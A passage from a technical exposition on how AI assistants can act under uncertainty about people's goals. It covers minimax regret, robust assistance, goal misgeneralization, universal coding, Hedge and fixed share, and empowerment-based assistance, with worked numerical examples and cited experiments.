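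The program reduces the remaining regret by asking yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's current bounds. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often either the current policy or its worst-case rival takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state. It therefore doesn't ask about a reward, even a very uncertain one, if neither policy ever takes that action in that state.

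In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50, although proving that the policy was near-optimal took longer. At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the remaining uncertainty about the person's preferences made no difference to what the assistant should do. A simpler method that always halved the widest interval reduced the total width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

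Regan and Boutilier found the same pattern in a task that shared computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the combinations. When they used maximin to guide the questions, the program asked about 68% of the combinations and still produced worse policies. In all these tests, a simulated user answered every question correctly. One wrong answer from a real person could exclude that person's true reward from the bounds, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

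### Unfamiliar users and teammates

An assistant that plans for the worst case can also guard against a wrong model of how the person behaves. *A Minimax Robust Approach for Learning to Assist Users with Pointing Tasks* (Behpour and Ziebart, 2015) proposes this for people whose motor impairments make it hard to use a mouse. The assistant chooses where the cursor starts but does not know which object on the screen the person needs to click.

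The model is called a minimax assistance game. In it, an opponent chooses the outcome, here how long the person will take to reach a given target from a given starting point, but not the target itself. The opponent tries to make the assistant's choice look as bad as possible. Its choices must agree with certain averages from recorded sessions but are otherwise unrestricted. With a suitable choice of averages, the predicted times follow Fitts's law, an established formula in which pointing time grows with the logarithm of distance divided by target size.

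The game guards against mistakes about how people perform, but it still takes the probabilities of the targets from data. It minimizes the worst expected loss, so it follows Wald's rule rather than Savage's. Behpour and Ziebart present it in a two-page proposal and report no trials with users.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) ran experiments with simulated partners. They trained policies to work with unfamiliar teammates, using an algorithm that kept adjusting the mixture of practice partners. One version of the algorithm favoured partners with whom the policy scored worst, which corresponds to maximin. Another favoured partners with whom the policy had the most regret. For comparison, they trained a third policy on an equal mixture of all the partners.

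One test was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players who both cooperate get 4 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The policies trained against nine fixed opponents and then met 512 new ones with similar behaviour. In the other test, two cooks prepared tomato soup together in a small kitchen. The results with new partners were:

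| Training rule | Dilemma, average score | Dilemma, largest regret | Cooking, average score | Cooking, largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 8.07 | 5.63 | 151 | 327 |
| Maximin payoff | 8.34 | 9.00 | 196 | 266 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 4.35 | 172 | 248 |

The comparison is cleaner in the Dilemma because the researchers could calculate everything exactly. Minimax regret lowered the average score from 8.54 to 8.23 and the largest regret from 4.97 to 3.79 against the nine training opponents, for which the equal mixture was the correct prior by construction. Maximin's largest regret was 9. It had trained almost entirely against an opponent who always defects, so it learned to defect and did not learn how to play against a cooperative one.

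The cooking results are harder to interpret. Both worst-case methods had higher averages than the equal mixture, even with the training partners. This would have been impossible with perfect training, since no policy can beat the best reply to an equal mixture on that same mixture. So part of the advantage must have come from easier learning, and Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture worked like a curriculum. They also suspect that minimax regret did worse than maximin on average because it requires the best possible score with each partner, and they had only rough estimates.

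They also prove a bound on how much a policy's largest regret can grow when every new partner is close enough to some training partner. But the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. For the Dilemma experiment, it allows an increase of 22.5 points, even though a player can score at most 15 in three rounds. They observed an increase of about half a point.

### Training on rare cases

Minimax regret can also help when evidence about a goal appears only rarely in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied systems that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal there. One of their examples is a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always heads for the corner would score almost as well as one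 that looks for cheese.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce a mouse with the wrong goal. Minimax regret rules this out. Because the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, however rare.

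The spare-room assistant can't see the person's goal, and the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve is 4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of their theorem for such cases that adds the unavoidable regret to the bound.

The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied α between 0.001% and 10%. Standard training, with mazes drawn at random, led to the wrong goal in two of the three kinds until α reached about 10%, while 1% was enough to prevent this in the third. The regret-based methods stored the mazes where the system seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible performance, and trained on those. When the task was to find cheese that was usually in the corner, all of these methods learned the right goal at an α of 1%, and some at lower values.

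The most effective method also made small random changes to the stored mazes and used an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked in every kind of maze at every α above zero. When the researchers replaced the exact calculation with the best score seen so far, it did worse than standard training in the most complex mazes, where the system had to collect keys and open chests. High scores were so hard to reach by chance in the rare mazes that the method underestimated regret there.

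A designer could train an assistant in the same way, by searching a set of simulated people for those it helps least compared with how much it could have helped them. This would find the woodworkers, whose poor results are hidden in an average over all users. But the search requires a correct score for every rare case, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume they have. The designer knows what the simulated people want because the designer invented them, but the simulation may leave out real people with unusual goals.

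### Improbable goals and unused options

The most common objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each goal is. If 999 people in 1,000 want the room empty, full plan A yields 9,970 units over 1,000 requests and modest help yields 6,000, yet minimax regret still recommends modest help. Defenders reply that the rule is meant for complete ignorance, and that someone with good records should use a narrow set of priors or a small ε, either of which leads to full plan A here.

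Even with a less pessimistic rule, the assistant needs some information about probabilities to choose between the full plans. Bonanno describes a version that gives weight h to an action's largest regret and 1 − h to its smallest. Each full plan then scores 30h and modest help scores 4, with lower scores being better. When h is below 2/15, the full plans beat modest help, but emptying the room and bolting down a workbench tie, even if almost nobody wants a workbench.

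Critics also object that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the assistant could sign a long lease with a lodger on the person's behalf, which would be worth 40 under goal A and −600 under goal B. At a prior of 0.9 its expected value is −24, so even a Bayesian would reject it. But it raises the best attainable payoff under goal A from 10 to 40, and the regrets become:

| Action | Regret if the goal is A | Regret if the goal is B | Largest regret |
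|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Full plan B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Modest help | 34 | 4 | 34 |
| Sign the lease | 0 | 610 | 610 |

Minimax regret now picks full plan A, although neither full plan A nor modest help has changed. Expected value and maximin never reverse the order of two actions in this way. One reply is that the available options ought to matter because regret compares an action with what the assistant could have done. This is not very convincing when the option is reckless. A better reply is that the designer should decide in advance which options to compare, leaving out anything the assistant has no authority to do, such as signing leases. The choice then depends on which options the designer leaves out.

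The list of goals matters in a similar way. Suppose someone adds a goal C, under which the person wants the room left exactly as it is. Modest help would then be worth −15, and doing nothing would be worth 0 under every goal. The largest regret of modest help rises to 15, compared with 10 for doing nothing. If the assistant must settle on one action, it now does nothing, no matter how improbable goal C is. For almost any kind of help, an imaginative designer could think of a goal that makes it look dangerous.

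Contamination solves much of this problem by limiting the total weight of far-fetched goals. If the assistant keeps its prior of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B but gives weight ε to anything else, including goal C, the worst expected regret of modest help is 4 + 11ε. This is less than 10, the regret of doing nothing, as long as ε is below 6/11. The assistant can still underestimate the worst regret if a goal is missing from its list. If it never considered goal C and the person turns out to have it, modest help has a regret of 15, although the assistant had calculated a maximum of 4.

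## Learning with a guarantee: universal coding and expert advice

The rules in the last section treat each decision as if it were the only one. But many assistants get to try again after finding out how the last attempt went, so they can aim to limit their total loss over all attempts, whatever the person turns out to want.

Two fields developed methods for learning with a guarantee, and the methods in both look a lot like Bayes' rule. Information theorists wanted to compress files without knowing what kind of file they would get, and computer scientists wanted to combine the forecasts of several advisers without knowing which one to trust.

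Suppose an assistant brings someone a drink every morning and considers two types of person possible. A coffee person wants coffee with probability 80% each morning, independently of other days, and tea otherwise. A tea person has these probabilities reversed. After the assistant serves a drink, the person reveals which one they wanted. This is full feedback, because the answer shows how well either drink would have done.

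### What a wrong prior costs in bits

Before it chooses a drink, the assistant has to predict what the person will want. Information theorists score predictions by logarithmic loss, which is log₂(1/q) bits when the predictor gave probability q to what happened. The loss is zero if q was 1, one bit if q was 1/2, and infinite if q was 0. As Koolen and de Rooij explain in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), any method of predicting a sequence item by item can be used to compress the sequence, and the compressed file's length in bits equals the total logarithmic loss, give or take rounding.

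Suppose the assistant has a list of sources, meaning probability models of the person's wishes. Here there are two, one for each kind of person. Source i gives a whole sequence of wishes x the probability Pᵢ(x), and the assistant gives source i the prior weight wᵢ. A Bayesian assistant predicts with the mixture

Q(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

From one morning to the next, this is ordinary Bayesian updating: each prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Because no term in the sum is negative, the sum is at least as large as any single term, so Q(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x). Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

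log₂(1/Q(x)) ≤ log₂(1/Pᵢ(x)) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of source i. The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits more than source i, no matter how long the sequence is.

If the prior gives tea people a weight of one in a hundred, the total extra loss with a tea person is at most 6.6 bits. If the weight is ten thousand times smaller, at one in a million, this limit rises by about 13 bits, to 19.9. For comparison, a predictor that knew it was dealing with a tea person would still lose about 264 bits in a year, because the person's wishes vary.

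The proof makes no assumption about where the sequence comes from. The person could follow a timetable, or deliberately pick drinks the assistant doesn't expect, and the inequality would still hold. Koolen and de Rooij likewise use algorithms that are Bayesian in form, without treating the prior as a statement of belief.

### Choosing weights for the worst case

A designer who distrusts the prior can choose weights that keep the largest extra loss small. With N sources, equal weights limit the extra loss to at most log₂N bits. The designer can do better if some of the sources are hard to tell apart, since confusing two similar sources adds little loss.

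Redundancy is the extra logarithmic loss from not knowing the source, averaged over the data that the source produces. The minimax redundancy is the smallest value that any predictor can guarantee for every source on the list. The redundancy-capacity theorem equates it with a quantity from the theory of communication:

minimax redundancy = max over priors of I(source; data)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the data reveal about which source produced them. Engineers call its maximum the capacity of a noisy channel because it limits how much information a sender can reliably transmit. In this case, the choice of source is like the message, and the data are like the channel's output. (Capacity can also measure how much influence a person has over what happens next.) Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, credit the theorem to Robert Gallager and,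 independently, to several others, including Lee Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia.

For any prior, the predictor with the lowest average redundancy is the mixture weighted by that prior, and its average redundancy equals the mutual information. The theorem then follows from the minimax theorem, as in the last section, and the least favourable prior is the one that maximises this mutual information.

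With one coffee source and one tea source, the least favourable prior is even odds. The redundancy is 0.28 bits after one morning and 0.93 bits after ten, and it approaches one bit as it becomes clear which kind of person the assistant is serving. It depends surprisingly little on how different the sources are. In Merhav and Feder's example, one source produces only zeros and another only ones. Mistaking one for the other would mean infinite loss, but a mixture of the two loses only one bit.

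Merhav and Feder show that almost all sources reach the worst-case target, not just a few odd ones, so the target is less pessimistic than it might seem. With a finite list, every source that has positive weight under the least favourable prior has a redundancy exactly equal to the capacity. With larger classes, no predictor can do much better than the capacity except on a small fraction of the sources. But that fraction is measured under the least favourable prior, so the result is little comfort to someone whose users mostly resemble one another.

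### A guarantee for every sequence

Redundancy is an average over data that one of the sources produced. In 1987 the information theorist Yuri Shtarkov found the best predictor without assuming that any of the sources produced the data. It gives each possible sequence the highest probability that any source gives it, divided by S, the sum of these highest probabilities over all sequences, which is usually more than one. On every sequence, this predictor loses exactly log₂S bits more than the source that gave that sequence the highest probability.

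*Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) gives a short argument that no other predictor matches Shtarkov's worst-case regret of log₂S. Probabilities must add up to one, so any different predictor gives some sequence a lower probability than Shtarkov's does, and its regret on that sequence is higher than log₂S.

For a single morning, each drink gets probability 0.8 from the source that favours it, so S is 1.6 and the regret is 0.68 bits, compared with a redundancy of 0.28 bits. Dividing S by the number of sources gives 0.8, which is also the chance of correctly guessing the kind of person from one morning's wish. As this guess becomes more reliable, S approaches 2 and the regret approaches one bit, the same limit as before. The regret for arbitrary sequences is never below the redundancy, but the gap can be small. *Sequential prediction under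 log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) puts the gap at about 0.72 bits per dimension for data that follow a bell curve around an unknown average.

Shtarkov's code is hard to compute, and the designer must know the length of the sequence in advance. Mixtures work without knowing the length and are usually easier to work with, although Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that for some simple lists of experts, every mixture does much worse than Shtarkov's code.

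### Half a logarithm per unknown number

In reality nobody would tell the assistant that the figure is 80%. It could instead allow any frequency between 0 and 1. That makes infinitely many sources, so it can't give each one a fair share of weight, but most of them make nearly identical predictions. After n mornings, the data can only pin down the frequency to within roughly 1/√n, so about √n different values are worth listing. The logarithm of √n is half the logarithm of n. With k unknown numbers, the cost is about

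(k/2) × log₂ n

plus a constant. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, attribute this result to Jorma Rissanen. For one unknown frequency and 1,000 mornings, it comes to about 5 bits. A predictor that knew the frequency was 80% would lose 722 bits over the same period.

Merhav and Feder stress that in families like this the exact shape of the prior hardly matters. Any prior density that stays clear of zero has the same main term and changes only the constant. A uniform prior, for example, leads to Laplace's rule, which predicts coffee with probability

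(coffee mornings so far + 1) / (all mornings so far + 2)

An alternative called Jeffreys' prior adds ½ and 1 instead of 1 and 2, and comes close to the best possible guarantee. An assistant that added nothing would use the raw frequency. If the person wanted coffee on each of the first five mornings, it would give tea a probability of zero on the sixth, and its loss would be infinite if the person then wanted tea.

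### From bits to drinks

People care more about the drink they get than about the assistant's predictions. Suppose the assistant always serves the drink to which it assigns the higher probability, and serves coffee if there is a tie. Its regret with a tea person is the number of wrong drinks it serves minus the number it would have served by always choosing tea.

Let D be the number of mornings so far on which the person wanted tea, minus the number on which they wanted coffee. Each wish for tea multiplies the odds on tea by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wish for coffee divides them by 4. If the assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 on coffee, it switches to tea when 4^D exceeds 99. Since 4³ = 64 and 4⁴ = 256, it serves coffee as long as D is 3 or less.

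For a tea person, D is a random walk. It starts at 0, goes up by one with probability 0.8 and down by one with probability 0.2, so it rises by 0.6 a morning on average. The expected regret follows from how long the walk spends at each level:

- The walk is certain to visit levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and spends an average of 1/0.6 mornings at each, counting any return visits.
- It reaches −1 with probability 1/4, −2 with probability 1/16, and so on. If it reaches one of these levels, it spends an average of 1/0.6 mornings there too. Since 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, all the negative levels together count as a third of a level.
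- Every morning of coffee costs 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 drinks on average, compared with serving tea.

The 0.6 cancels, so each level costs exactly one drink, and the total is 4⅓. The same sum for other starting odds, over an unlimited number of mornings, gives:

| Starting odds on coffee | Serves coffee while D is at most | Tea person's expected regret | Coffee person's expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
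| 1 to 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 99 to 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 9 | 10.33 | 0.000001 |

For every fourfold increase in the assistant's starting odds on coffee, a tea person loses roughly one more drink. Even with an absurdly overconfident assistant, they lose only about ten drinks in a lifetime. If the assistant starts at even odds, a coffee person loses a third of a drink. If it also tossed a coin on ties instead of serving coffee, both kinds of people would have an expected regret of 0.83 drinks, the smallest worst-case regret possible here.

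If 1% of people are tea people, the 99-to-1 assistant is better on average, with an expected regret of 0.05 drinks compared with 0.34 at even odds. The even-odds assistant is better when the share of tea people is above about 10%. So a designer whose records show 1%, but who thinks the true figure for new users could easily be 15%, should probably start at even odds.

Regret is so low here because the two kinds of people are easy to tell apart. Suppose instead that coffee people want coffee on only 51% of mornings and tea people want tea on 51%. Each wish then changes the odds by only 4%. Starting from 99 to 1, the assistant needs 115 more wishes for tea than for coffee before it switches to tea. A tea person's expected regret is 139.5 drinks, spread over about 7,000 mornings of coffee that each add very little. Regret over a fixed period is highest somewhere between these cases, when the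 person's preference is strong enough to matter but too weak to detect quickly.

Merhav and Feder's general argument bounds the expected regret in all such cases. If the person matches a source with weight w, and each wrong drink counts as a loss of 1, the expected regret over n mornings is at most √(2n × ln(1/w)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a year and a weight of one in a hundred, the bound is 58 drinks, which is much more than 4.33, but it holds for any list of sources.

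### Hedge

The argument about drinks assumed that the person's wishes were random and matched one of the sources. Someone might instead alternate between tea and coffee, starting with tea. The even-odds assistant wrongly serves coffee on the first day. The wish for tea then shifts the odds towards tea, so the assistant serves tea on the second day, when the person wants coffee. That makes the odds even again, and the cycle repeats. The assistant gets all 365 drinks wrong in a year, whereas always serving tea would have got 182 wrong.

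The mixture bound still keeps the assistant's logarithmic loss within 0.7 bits of the better source's throughout. But both sources predict this person worse than a coin toss would, so predicting nearly as well as the better one doesn't help the assistant choose a drink.

At even odds, the assistant simply serves whichever drink the person has wanted more often. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, call this strategy "Follow-the-Leader" and give a similar example in which its regret is about half the number of rounds. The standard remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities that change gradually. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. It works with experts, here "always serve coffee" and "always serve tea", and a learning rate η (eta):

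1. Give each expert i a starting weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one.
2. Pick an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and follow its advice.
3. Find out the loss, between 0 and 1, that each expert would have had this round.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), rescale the weights to sum to one, and go back to step 2.

If the loss is logarithmic and η is 1, step 4 is exactly Bayes' rule. With a smaller η, the learner reacts more slowly to each piece of evidence.

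De Rooij and colleagues prove the guarantee in a way that recalls the mixture bound. They define the "mix loss" of a round as −1/η times the logarithm of the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). Over T rounds, if expert i has a total loss of Lᵢ, the mix losses add up to

−(1/η) × ln(w₁e^(−ηL₁) + w₂e^(−ηL₂) + …)

Keeping only the term for expert i shows that this is at most Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)/η. An inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's shows that Hedge's expected loss in each round exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. Putting the two together:

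expected regret against expert i ≤ ln(1/wᵢ)/η + ηT/8

Raising the learning rate reduces the loss from a bad prior but increases the loss from overreacting. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln(1/wᵢ)/T), which gives a bound of √(T ln(1/wᵢ)/2).

With two equally weighted experts and a year of mornings, the best η is about 0.12 and the bound is 11 drinks. So for the person who alternates, Hedge gets at most about 193 drinks wrong on average, while the even-odds Bayesian got 365 wrong. If tea starts with a weight of one in a hundred, the bound is 29 drinks if the designer sets η for that weight, but 43 if η stays at 0.12. If tea starts at one in a million, the bound is 50 drinks with the best η.

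This protection increases regret when the person is an ordinary coffee or tea person. With equal weights and η = 0.12, Hedge's expected regret from the random-walk sum is 6.1 drinks for either kind, compared with the even-odds Bayesian's 1.33 for a tea person and 0.33 for a coffee person. Hedge chooses at random, so it still sometimes serves the wrong drink for weeks after the evidence is clear.

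De Rooij and colleagues reduce this disadvantage with an algorithm called FlipFlop, which alternates between Follow-the-Leader and a version of Hedge that lowers its learning rate over time. Up to constant factors, its regret is no worse than Follow-the-Leader's on easy data and no worse than Hedge's guarantee on hard data. A designer therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether people's wishes will be well behaved.

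Some decisions don't need this protection. Haussler and colleagues show that, for a wide range of loss functions, the worst-case regret with N experts is either proportional to log N regardless of the number of rounds T, or grows at least as fast as √(T log N). The logarithmic bound applies to logarithmic and squared error, while the faster growth applies to choices such as whether to serve coffee or tea. If one adviser recommends 18 degrees and another 22, a heating assistant can set 20 and be nearly right either way, but an assistant serving coffee or tea has no similar compromise.

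### Goals that change

So far the comparison has been with a single source or a single drink, but a coffee person may become a tea person. After a year, the assistant has seen about 219 more wishes for coffee than for tea, so its odds on coffee are around 4²¹⁹ to 1. If the person changes then, those odds become a badly wrong prior, even though they came from good evidence. Reversing them will take about another year of wishes, and the assistant will serve over 200 more wrong drinks than it would have by switching to tea at once.

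Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a simple repair, now known as fixed share. After each update, the learner takes a small share α (alpha) of the total weight and divides it equally among all N experts:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N

No expert's weight can then fall below α/N. With two sources and an α of 1%, the lowest possible weight on tea is 0.005. The assistant therefore switches to tea after at most four wishes for tea in a row, however long the person has been drinking coffee. A person who still usually prefers coffee but happens to want tea four days in a row will also get tea on the fifth. The chance of wanting tea on all of any given four days is 1 in 625 for such a person.

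Fixed share looks like an engineering trick, but Koolen and de Rooij describe it as a Bayesian mixture over sequences of sources. Its prior is that every morning, with probability α, someone draws the source afresh from the list. The mixture bound applies to it directly. A particular sequence with m unbroken stretches over t mornings has a prior weight of at least

N^(−m) × α^(m−1) × (1 − α)^(t−m)

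Over two years with one change halfway through, and an α of 1%, the extra loss is at most 19 bits compared with a predictor that knew the day of the change. The plain mixture would lose over 400 bits. If the designer had known to expect one change in two years and set α to match, the bound would be 13 bits.

The weakness of fixed share is that someone has to choose α beforehand, and Koolen and de Rooij show that the penalty for a bad choice can grow in proportion to time. In the example, 11 of the 19 bits come from the 728 mornings without a change. Koolen and de Rooij also describe versions that lower the switching rate over time or learn it from the data.

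*Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) combines the same sharing step with Hedge for actions with losses between 0 and 1. It bounds tracking regret, also called shifting regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of experts. With the best settings for one change in two years, the bound is 57 drinks, whatever the person wants. An ordinary Bayesian can do far better than that if the person never changes, and far worse if they do.

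### Which prior, and which guarantee

Researchers designed Hedge and fixed share to avoid assumptions about the data, yet both start with weights and multiply each by a measure of how well that expert did. A Bayesian who chose a prior out of belief also gets the log₂(1/w) guarantee, whether or not the belief was accurate. The two camps can therefore agree on most of the method, but they disagree about which starting weights to use and whether to judge the result by the average over likely people or the worst case over everyone on the list.

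The mixture bound lets an assistant combine an estimated prior with a uniform one and keep some of the benefit of each. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 possible goals on its list, and its prior, estimated from records, gives the true goal a weight of one in a million. It could predict with a blend of 90% of that prior and 10% of a uniform one. On any sequence, the blend loses at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, more than the recorded prior alone. It also gives every goal a weight of at least one in 10,000, which caps the extra loss at 13.3 bits instead of 19.9. This is much like the contamination rule from the last section, except that with repeated feedback the protection adds almost no loss.

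Someone might still worry that insisting on a Bayesian method rules out something better. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, proves that, for logarithmic loss, it rules out very little. Take any set of sources, however large and strange, and any predictor at all. There is then a prior on that set whose Bayesian mixture has an expected total loss at most

8 log₂ n + a smaller term

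above the predictor's, for every source in the set and every number of observations n.

This is weak as practical advice, because the theorem supports using some prior but not any particular one. The proof builds the prior from the predictor it has to match, so it doesn't help anyone who lacks a good predictor. Ryabko says the main step remaining is to find a general method for constructing the prior, and also recalls classical results in which many priors never lead to good predictions, however much data arrives. The numbers are also large for a single user. Over a year of mornings, 8 log₂ n is 68 bits, about a quarter of what a predictor that knew the person's type would lose.

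The result also assumes that one of the sources produced the data. It can fail if the sequence can be anything and the aim is to keep up with the best member of a set of experts. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs sets of experts for which some predictor's regret becomes negligible per round, while every Bayesian mixture of those experts has regret that grows in proportion to time. Such sets must be uncountable. The mixture bound rules out this failure for finite sets, so it matters little for an assistant with a finite list of goals.

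### What the guarantee leaves out

All these bounds compare the assistant with the best member of a class, and that member may be bad. If the person wants water every morning, an assistant that considers only coffee and tea can have zero regret and never serve a drink they like. Regret needn't be much worse when the person fits none of the sources. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) finds that the smallest guaranteed regret, still measured against the best source the learner considers, depends mainly on which sources those are, and is about the same when the data come from a larger set. There is no guarantee relative to a source with a weight of zero, since log₂(1/0) is infinite.

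Adding more goals to the list reduces this risk but weakens the guarantee. With 10⁴⁰⁰ equally weighted experts, as many as there were possible goals in the Minecraft game, Hedge's bound during the first 460 rounds is higher than the largest possible loss. But the guarantee depends on the combined weight of all the experts that would do about equally well. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a bound of this type, which compares the learner with a weighted group of experts. The weights on two houses that differ by a single block can then be added together, so a prior that spreads its weight over many near misses is safer than its weight on the exact goal suggests.

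The assistant also needs to be told, after every round, how well each of its options would have done. With bandit feedback, it learns only about the drink it served, so a confident assistant may never find out that it is wrong. Finally, it needs more rounds to use what it has learned, and the spare-room assistant doesn't get any.

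## Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant that gets only one attempt can also use it to make things easier for the person, whatever their goal is. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could pick the person up and carry them, but it would have to know where they are going. It could instead clear a path, which is useful for any destination.

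### Influence measured in bits

To build such an assistant, a designer needs a number for how much the person can bring about. The usual choice is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the later state of the world:

empowerment in state s = max over p of I(actions; later state | s)

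Here p is a probability distribution over action sequences of a fixed length, and I is mutual information. The distribution p is used only for measurement, not to predict how the person will act.

Suppose someone must leave a hallway through one of two doors, each leading to a different room. If they choose by tossing a coin, their action carries one bit of information about where they end up. No other way of choosing would make it carry more, so their empowerment is 1 bit. With four doors to four different rooms, it is 2 bits. When each action always leads to the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A fifth door into one of the same four rooms adds nothing. If the person with two doors ends up in the room they didn't choose 10% of the time, their empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If a robot carries them to a random room whatever they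 do, it is zero.

In the spare-room case, suppose that after modest help the person could spend a day emptying the room, spend it building the workshop, or leave the boxes where they are. These three possible outcomes give modest help a score of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If each full plan leaves only one outcome within reach, each scores zero. The assistant therefore chooses modest help, as it would under minimax regret, but it doesn't need a table of payoffs.

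### From blocks to a lunar lander

Du and colleagues' method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to whatever other reward the assistant has. In their first test, blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid and the assistant could move the blocks. They compared it with assistants that kept a posterior over a list of goals. Over 100 trials with each method, counting steps only in successful trials, the results were:

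| Assistant | Trapped in a corner: success | Steps | Trapped in the centre: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal: two candidates, one correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal: two candidates, neither correct | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers goal: every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

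Inferring the goal was the better method when the list of possible goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and the two stayed stuck. This failure is partly due to the particular method, since an assistant with a better model of the person's behaviour could have learned something from the waiting.

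Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers substituted the variance in where the craft ended up over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that received the empowerment bonus, which taught it to steady the craft.

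Both copilots also received a reward for landing in the right place during training, so the study shows only that empowerment is useful when added to a goal. When the researchers gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing. They found a good weight by counting successful landings, which they could do only because they knew what the players wanted.

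### Larger problems and real programmers

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the idea to larger environments. They replaced the maximum over all possible behaviour with the person's actual behaviour. The result, which they call effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's current action and a state some random number of steps later, summed over time with later steps discounted.

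The ESR method trains neural networks to tell apart the states that actually followed and states picked at random. One network takes the person's action into account and another doesn't. The difference between their predictions estimates how much the action affected what followed, and the assistant receives that difference as its reward.

On the blocks task, ESR and AvE did about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while ESR still helped. The researchers also tested ESR in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. The average scores were:

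| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the reward was a weak baseline, scoring barely above random play in one kitchen and below it in the other two. AssistanceZero has since shown that inference can do much better, so these scores are stronger evidence that ESR outperforms AvE than that inferring goals is a poor approach.

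In a successor paper, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to programming. They observe that someone typing predictable code has little influence over what comes next, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To train such an assistant, they cut existing programs off at random points and use a language model to find the longest stretch of the real continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

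In a blind study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. In simulations it beat models trained on continuations of fixed length, which suggests that choosing where to stop helped.

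The method doesn't infer what the program is for, but the language model's probabilities amount to a detailed prior over what programmers write next. If someone has an unusual plan, the assistant can still confidently suggest code that fits the usual one.

### The even-handed prior

Myers and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why more empowerment should mean more of what the person wants. If E is effective empowerment and J is the average reward the person achieves, then for a long enough horizon

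√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. Raising E therefore raises the minimum that J can be. It doesn't follow that the assistant with the highest E also gives the highest J.

The proof needs several assumptions:

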